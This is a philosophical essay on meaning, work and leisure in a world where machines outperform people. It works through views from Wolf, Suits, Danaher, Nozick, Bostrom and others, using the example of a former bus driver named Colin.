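Colin is 46 and used to drive a bus. He makes breakfast for his son, walks him to school and spends the rest of the morning rebuilding an old motorbike. At lunchtime he takes soup to his mother, who has a bad hip, and in the evening he plays for a pub darts team. He knows machines could do all of this better.

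### What a meaningful life needs

*Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) points out that people who say work gives life meaning define and use the word "meaning" inconsistently. They may mean a sense of purpose, self-fulfilment or just having a direction. The American philosopher Susan Wolf gives a more exact definition in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), where she argues that a life has meaning when someone is actively engaged with things that they love and that are worth loving. A bored doctor's work is worthwhile but doesn't meet this standard, because the doctor doesn't love it. Wolf also doubts that Sudoku is worth a life, even for someone who is blissfully happy doing it all day.

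This definition doesn't require a person to be better than a machine. Much of Colin's day easily meets it, because he loves his son and his mother, and they are worth loving. It is less certain that the motorbike and the darts qualify, and Wolf admits that she has no complete theory of what has worth.

*The Meanings of Lives*, an earlier essay of hers, is less comforting because it also requires the engagement to be at least somewhat successful. One of her examples is a scientist whose life's work becomes useless when somebody else announces the same breakthrough a few weeks before he would have reached it. If machines could do all of science, every scientist would be in his position from the start. Colin would not, because his part in his son's childhood is not something anyone else could complete before him.

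Other philosophers put more weight on contribution. Ben Bramble, in *Consequentialism about Meaning in Life* (2015), argues that a life is meaningful if the world is better in some way because the person existed. If Colin stayed at home, a machine would bring his mother a better lunch, so cooking the soup himself makes no useful difference. His visit still does, as long as she would rather see him than the machine. On this view Colin can still have a meaningful life, but most of the meaning will come through people who would miss him.

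Views based on achievement are more favorable to Colin's work on the motorbike. In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process by which someone competently brings about a result. The result needn't be valuable in itself, so rebuilding an engine would count. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm think that the size of an achievement also depends on the value of what it produces. By their standard, Colin's achievement is smaller if anyone can have a perfect motorbike for free.

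Danaher and Nyholm are mainly worried about workplaces. Suppose a woman who used to plan bus timetables now approves the ones that software writes. The buses run better than before, but neither she nor anyone else can take much credit for it. Danaher and Nyholm call this an *achievement gap*. The planner may keep her salary for years without noticing exactly what she has lost. The achievement gap is the reverse of the more familiar responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame.

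### Suits's grasshopper

In Aesop's fable, the ant works all summer while the grasshopper plays, and the grasshopper starves in winter. Bernard Suits, who taught philosophy at the University of Waterloo, made the grasshopper his hero in *The Grasshopper* (1978). The book offers a definition of games and argues that an ideal life would consist of playing them.

The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes Suits's short definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." His longer definition has four parts. The player has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a dart into a small patch of the board. The player uses only the means that the rules allow. The rules forbid more efficient means, so a darts player can't walk up and push the dart into the board by hand. Finally,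 the player accepts the rules because the game couldn't exist without them. Suits calls this acceptance the *lusory attitude*, from the Latin for play.

An outsider misses the attitude. In a passage from the book, reprinted in Broadview Press' *Philosophizing About Games*, one man wants to get from A to C because there is a good concert at C. Another wants to get there without going through B, and before Robinson does. The concert-goer can't see why anybody should avoid B until he realises the other man is in a race.

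The same journey can therefore be a game for one person and not for another. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman recalls that Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole with skis and dog sleds in December 1911, a month before Robert Falcon Scott, who had abandoned his motor sledges. Amundsen took dogs because they were the best transport he could get. People who ski to the Pole today could fly there instead, so they have chosen an obstacle that Amundsen would have been glad to avoid.

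Suits then imagines a world where nobody has to do anything. Machines that respond to thought supply whatever people want, psychologists have cured every disturbance, and science is complete. There is no need for government, and Suits thinks there would be no art either. He argues that work has always been heading toward this, because we work to get something else and try to keep the necessary sacrifice as small as possible. Ideally, then, there would be no work at all. People who still wanted to strive for something would have to take on obstacles they could have avoided, and by his definition that is playing a game.

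One of his characters, Striver, builds houses although machines already provide them. Another, Seeker, does science although computers hold all the answers. He refuses to look them up, just as someone who enjoys crosswords refuses to look at the solutions. Suits says that both are playing games. Colin is also playing a game when he spends a month restoring an engine that a machine could restore overnight.

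The soup fits badly because, if Colin cooks it only for the enjoyable obstacle, his mother might fairly feel that she is just part of his game. Skepticus, a disciple who argues with the Grasshopper in the book, similarly objects that people want to be a mixture of grasshopper and ant.

Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay*, a doctoral thesis that draws on Suits's unpublished papers, finds a problem with Suits's definition of a game. Playing has to be voluntary, but people with nothing else to do hardly play by choice. Yorke's solution relies on a passage in which Suits allows them to stop using their machines. They could then go back to work, so playing would be a choice again.

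A second, more damaging objection is that Suits never described the games he had in mind. He wanted games that would absorb as much energy as people now spend on making a living, and he thought we should start inventing them. Yorke argues that people who had never needed anything would have a culture so unlike ours that we can't know what their games would be, so we have no reason to accept that playing them is the ideal life. Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), adds that we would need a clear idea of the games if we have to design them ourselves.

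Suits's own book suggests part of an answer by describing *open* games, which have no winning move, such as keeping a table-tennis rally going for as long as possible or staying in character in a game of make-believe. These games are familiar and could go on for a long time, but it is fair to doubt that they could fill eighty years. *Utopia and the meaning of life* avoids this difficulty by reading Suits's utopia as a way of advising people in the present to look for challenges and enjoy them for their own sake. Yorke reaches a similar reading. The advice is sensible, but reading Suits this way means giving up the claim that games would be enough.

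### Danaher's two utopias

Danaher builds on Suits in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), but he first argues that work, which he defines as anything people do for pay or in the hope of pay, is bad for most people. He says it puts them under an employer's control, is increasingly insecure, distributes income unfairly, and takes over the rest of their lives. He thinks these faults belong to the whole system, so workers can't escape them by changing jobs. He would therefore like machines to take over sooner.

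The writer David Chapman largely agrees about work. In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (October 2026), he argued that only a minority find their work meaningful, and that many of the others like the company but not the tasks. (A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn for the better that averts disaster.) The evidence is more mixed than either of them allows, since nearly all the workers in the supposedly useless jobs that Hussam and colleagues mention found their work meaningful.

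Danaher is much less optimistic about machines taking over everything else. He fears that they will cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world, and that people will become passive, with things done for them and to them. He considers two ways of avoiding this.

In the *cyborg utopia*, people merge with machines to keep up with them. Colin might have an implant that let him understand engines as well as any machine does, or take part in medical research. People could then go on changing the world, and this would keep more of our present values than a life of games would. But Danaher has doubts about it, because the technology is remote, people would depend on whoever made and maintained it, and an arms race in upgrades might preserve the competition that made work so bad. If the implant does the thinking, Colin also faces an achievement gap again, as chess players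 did when human partners stopped adding much to chess engines.

Danaher prefers the *virtual utopia*. He uses "virtual" for any activity whose stakes people have set up themselves and know to be limited, which includes darts and the motorbike as well as computer simulations. He also borrows an idea from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought no single community could be ideal for everyone and proposed a framework in which people could found, join and leave communities as they liked. Colin could live in a town whose residents had agreed to do their own cooking and repairs, while his neighbour might prefer one where people spent their days in elaborate simulated worlds.

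Most of Colin's day would survive in the virtual utopia, and some of it would improve because he would have more time for it. Danaher insists that much of this life is real. A player who learns to hit a treble twenty has a real skill, and the friends he makes on the team are real friends. But he gives up contributing to the world outside the game. People in the virtual utopia achieve things, in Bradford's sense, but that outside world would be much the same if they didn't.

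### Nozick's machines

Nozick also gave the best-known objection to this kind of life. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he imagined an *experience machine*. A customer chooses two years of experiences, then floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain, believing the events are really happening. After two years the customer comes out and chooses the next two. Nozick expected most of us to refuse, because we want to actually do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that people haven't made.

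Yorke is not persuaded. He compares a man who builds a car from a kit for amusement with a man who has the experience of building one in the tank. Where cars are free, he says, the only difference is that the first man ends up with a car nobody needs. But this seems to overlook a difference in the process. The man in the tank hasn't touched any bolts, so he hasn't learned where they go by getting them wrong. If part of the value lies in the process, as Bradford and Yorke himself think, the man in the tank has missed that part. Yorke makes a stronger point when he says that contact with reality may matter less to people whose reality is bleak.

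In any case, the objection mostly does not apply to Danaher's virtual utopia, because the darts players know they are playing, really throw the darts, and play against real people.

Nozick's less famous *result machine* is a closer match for superhuman capability. It produces in the world any result its owner would have produced. Nozick thought we would reject this machine too, because it would live our lives for us. Yorke replies that its owner should immediately use it to cure every cancer. He adds that a sewing machine also saves its owner effort, but nobody thinks it lives her life for her. So Nozick's objection can apply only to machines that leave their owners nothing to do.

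Yorke must be right about cancer. But a person can be obliged to press the button and still lose something by it, for example if they were a doctor who had spent thirty years looking for the cure. *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (Teslo, 2026) goes much further. Teslo, who trained in biology, thinks curing disease is a noble aim but argues that a vague promise of it isn't worth a permanent loss of standing for most people. The argument depends heavily on the promise being vague, because if the cure were certain, it would be hard to defend that view to someone who needed it. Teslo leaves open whether we face such a choice.

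### Bostrom and deep redundancy

Nick Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), thinks people underestimate the problem when they accept the end of jobs but assume, as they often do, that hobbies, exercise and family life will fill the gap. He calls the loss of jobs *shallow redundancy* and distinguishes it from *deep redundancy*, the loss of all instrumental reasons to act, meaning reasons to do one thing in order to bring about another.

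Much of what people do in their free time has such reasons behind it. Colin walks to school partly to keep fit, but a sufficiently advanced drug could keep him fitter. He reads the workshop manual to learn about carburettors, but a machine might one day put the knowledge straight into his brain. He chooses his son's shoes, though software would better predict which pair the boy will like. Bostrom even includes parenting among these activities, if a robot could bring up a child better than its parents.

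His list of what could still give life value begins with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily. Second is the quality of experience apart from how pleasant it is, such as taking in great music or understanding something deep. Third is *autotelic* activity, which people do for its own sake. Fourth is artificial purpose, a goal someone takes on to have something to aim at. Last is what he calls sociocultural entanglement, the web of traditions, promises and other people's wishes that gives a person reasons a machine can't satisfy for them.

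Colin's day has something from all five. He enjoys the walk, notices the light on the canal, likes working on the engine, wants his team to win, and has a mother who wants to see him. Bostrom doesn't need any one of these to be enough on its own. The first two, enjoying and noticing, require only that Colin be awake. A life made only of them might be delightful, but by Wolf's definition it would have little meaning, because he wouldn't be actively engaged in anything.

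Bostrom worries less about boredom than Suits, who took it to be the great danger, because people with that much control over their own brains could switch it off. That leaves the question of whether they ought to have been bored. Most of us wouldn't envy a man who had altered himself to be fascinated by counting blades of grass, even though he would feel no lack of anything.

### Purposes that people set for themselves

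It can seem that a purpose we invent just to have one must be a sham. Suits tells a story about this in which a businessman, J. B. Lovegold, realises that he has been keeping a weaker rival, N. Croach, in business because competing is more fun than making the largest possible profit. He has been playing a game for over a year without knowing it. Suits thought that someone who discovered this would feel either chagrin or delight, depending on what they thought of games.

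In an unpublished piece that Yorke describes, Suits imagines people in a golden age who are extremely bored because they have everything. They relieve their boredom by adopting rules that make life difficult. Generations later, their descendants have forgotten that anyone chose the rules, so they work hard to abolish the difficulty, succeed, and are bored again. *The Grasshopper* ends with a similar worry. Its title character imagines people who can't bear to think that they are only playing, so they persuade themselves that their games are necessary for survival and end utopia by banning the machines.

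Suits was less sure of his own proposal than his admirers sometimes are. Conti, the political theorist who fears for vocations, would say he was right to worry. But a purpose can be worth having even if someone invented it. A village doesn't need a brass band, and someone had to decide to start one, yet playing in it can be among the best parts of a person's week.

The main difficulty with self-chosen goals is sticking to them, since anyone who sets a goal can also drop it. The software engineer Fernando Borretti (2026) argues in his essay *No Man Is an Island* that enthusiasm, like other emotions, soon passes, and that between bursts of it people keep going because they hope others will use their work and think well of them for it. Borretti had expected to go on designing programming languages for pleasure once AI wrote the code, but he found it hard to care because people no longer read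 code and so had no use for a new language. He concludes that without a community of people who can use one another's work, private study mostly stops as well.

This is only one man's experience, and programming languages are tools, so they are unusually easy to make pointless. A poem or a tune doesn't lose its audience in the same way. But Borretti has identified a weakness in any proposal that relies on people amusing themselves alone. Colin is more likely to finish the motorbike if he has promised his brother a ride on it in June. He goes to darts nights even in the rain because his team would otherwise be a player short, and his obligation to the other players is real even though the match is artificial.

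### Helping when a machine would do it better

In Suits's utopia no harm can come to anyone, so there is very little need for kindness. Yorke devotes a chapter to whether virtue would still be possible there and concludes that it would. In a less perfect world people would still have health problems and bad days, and the question would be whether they should want help from a person rather than a machine.

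Michael Stocker, in *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories* (1976), describes a patient who is cheered by a friend's visit until the friend sincerely explains that he came out of duty. The patient has had the visit and the conversation but is still disappointed, because he thought his friend came for his sake. If even a human visitor can fail in this way, a machine that was better at cheering people up would not necessarily be a better visitor.

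Colin's mother may feel the same about the soup, preferring his even though she knows the machine's is better. Bostrom argues that one person can give another a purpose by wanting something specifically from them. Her wish gives Colin a reason to cook that he didn't make up himself.

But Colin ought to leave her tablets to the machine and spend the time talking to her, like the carer whose patient would be safer with a robot. The same applies to much of the help people give strangers. A food bank volunteer may be kind and good company, but most people in the queue have come for food, and few will miss the volunteer once a machine delivers it to their homes. Helping someone keeps its meaning best where the two people already matter to each other. This is hard on those who have few such people in their lives and now meet others mainly by being useful to them.

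### Whether people would still seek one another out

Borretti thinks that even friendship is at risk. In *We Won't "Just Hang Out"* (28 October 2026), he disputes the common idea that people will spend a future of leisure in one another's company. That idea assumes that there are people to meet, that they want to see you, and that you want to see them. He expects all three assumptions to fail.

He says people mostly meet through work, education and shared projects, which would lose their point. As a teenager he couldn't get Linux to run on his computer, so he asked for help in chatrooms and made friends there. Today he would ask Claude. He still has the friends he made before AI, but younger people won't have had the chance to make friends that way. The alternatives to company also keep getting better and cheaper, and many people already go home from work and watch TikTok. He adds that people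 who have never had to learn or struggle would be dull, and quotes Conti, who expects endless leisure to pass in "diminished, tiresome company".

Chapman, writing two days earlier, was far more hopeful. He argues that meanings are always fading and being replaced by new ones, so there is no reason to expect a world with less meaning overall. He suggests that people could keep the pleasant, sociable side of work without the tedium, in something like a greatly improved village. He also responds to the fear that people who have everything will have nothing to hope for. They might be better off without hope, he says, because it distracts them from the present, the only place they will ever find meaning. This is hard to accept as it stands, since Colin enjoys working on his motorbike partly because he is looking forward to riding it.

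Villages are awkward evidence for Chapman because villagers used to need one another to get the harvest in, and the improved version would have to hold together without that need. In Marienthal, where people were hungry, the clubs shrank, but Kuwaiti men with secure incomes still fill one another's reception rooms in the evening. Young children also make friends without being useful to each other, as long as they see each other often. Borretti is probably wrong that people must need each other before they can be friends, but he may well be right that many adults meet because they need each other, and that replacing this would take deliberate effort.

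Competition from screens is a harder objection to answer, because Trammell's argument about entertainment also applies to friends, whose company has to be worth leaving home for.

In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (2026), Clara Collier makes the opposite prediction, that relationships will be what is left when machines do everything else, and she also fears the outcome. Her example is the eighteenth-century court, the closest thing to a purely relational world she can think of. She describes aristocrats who were rich, did not work for pay or look to work for meaning, and got land and positions through the people they knew.

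Courtiers had to please one another because favour brought land and income. If everyone had a secure income by right, favour would matter less, and an unpopular person could stay that way without risking their livelihood. But people would still compete for attention and rank, and someone with little charm could no longer earn respect by being good at a job. Colin would manage, since he is easy company, but the shy man who was content in a warehouse would have lost the job where his shyness didn't matter.

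### What the heads of AI companies say

The people building the machines have mostly been reassuring. Burke quotes Elon Musk's prediction of a time when "no job is needed" and Sam Altman's hope for a "renaissance of creativity and discovery". These are forecasts, but Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, give some reasons for optimism in their essays.

Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a task doesn't become meaningless just because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't seem to trouble them much. He spends a lot of time swimming, playing video games and talking to friends, none of which has economic value. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that society will have to stop tying people's worth to the economic value they produce.

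This argument works well for activities people value, but it is weaker for roles in which they are needed. An average bus driver can accept that better drivers exist, yet he might mind a good deal if the buses ran perfectly without drivers.

Amodei also appeals to history, suggesting that hunter-gatherers might have imagined life to be "meaningless without hunting" (quoted in a version of Lederman's essay in the University of Texas magazine Life & Letters, 2026). In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman similarly writes that a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs and are only playing games to amuse ourselves. He hopes that the jobs of the far future will look just as fake to us, and he has no doubt that they will feel important to the people who do them.

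The comparison shows that people are bad at imagining what their descendants will care about. But hunters' descendants farmed, built, taught and nursed, and other people depended on all of that work, so the comparison is no evidence of what happens when no such work is left. Altman's future workers sound rather like the carpenter in *The Grasshopper*, who may be making a move in an ancient game whose rules he has forgotten. Suits wasn't confident that the carpenter would be happy to learn this.

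Teslo doubts that the companies understand what people are afraid of. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans that Anthropic published in 2026, 64 per cent were worried about losing jobs to AI, the most common fear in every state. When pollsters ask Americans whether the government should respond with well-paid jobs or direct payments, they overwhelmingly choose jobs. Teslo takes this to mean that they want a place in society as well as an income, and thinks technology leaders miss this when they respond by promising to cure cancer. Teslo adds that Altman seemed to recognise the problem in a recent interview. Some respondents, however, may choose jobs because they trust a wage more than they trust a government to keep paying them.

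In *Human life in a post AGI world*, the economist Tyler Cowen worries that people alive now will have too much meaning rather than too little, and that living through such dramatic events will exhaust them. He says that AI has made him busier and that he works much harder. But he also thinks that many jobs will still require people, so his prediction is about the years of change, and Colin's son would grow up after those years.
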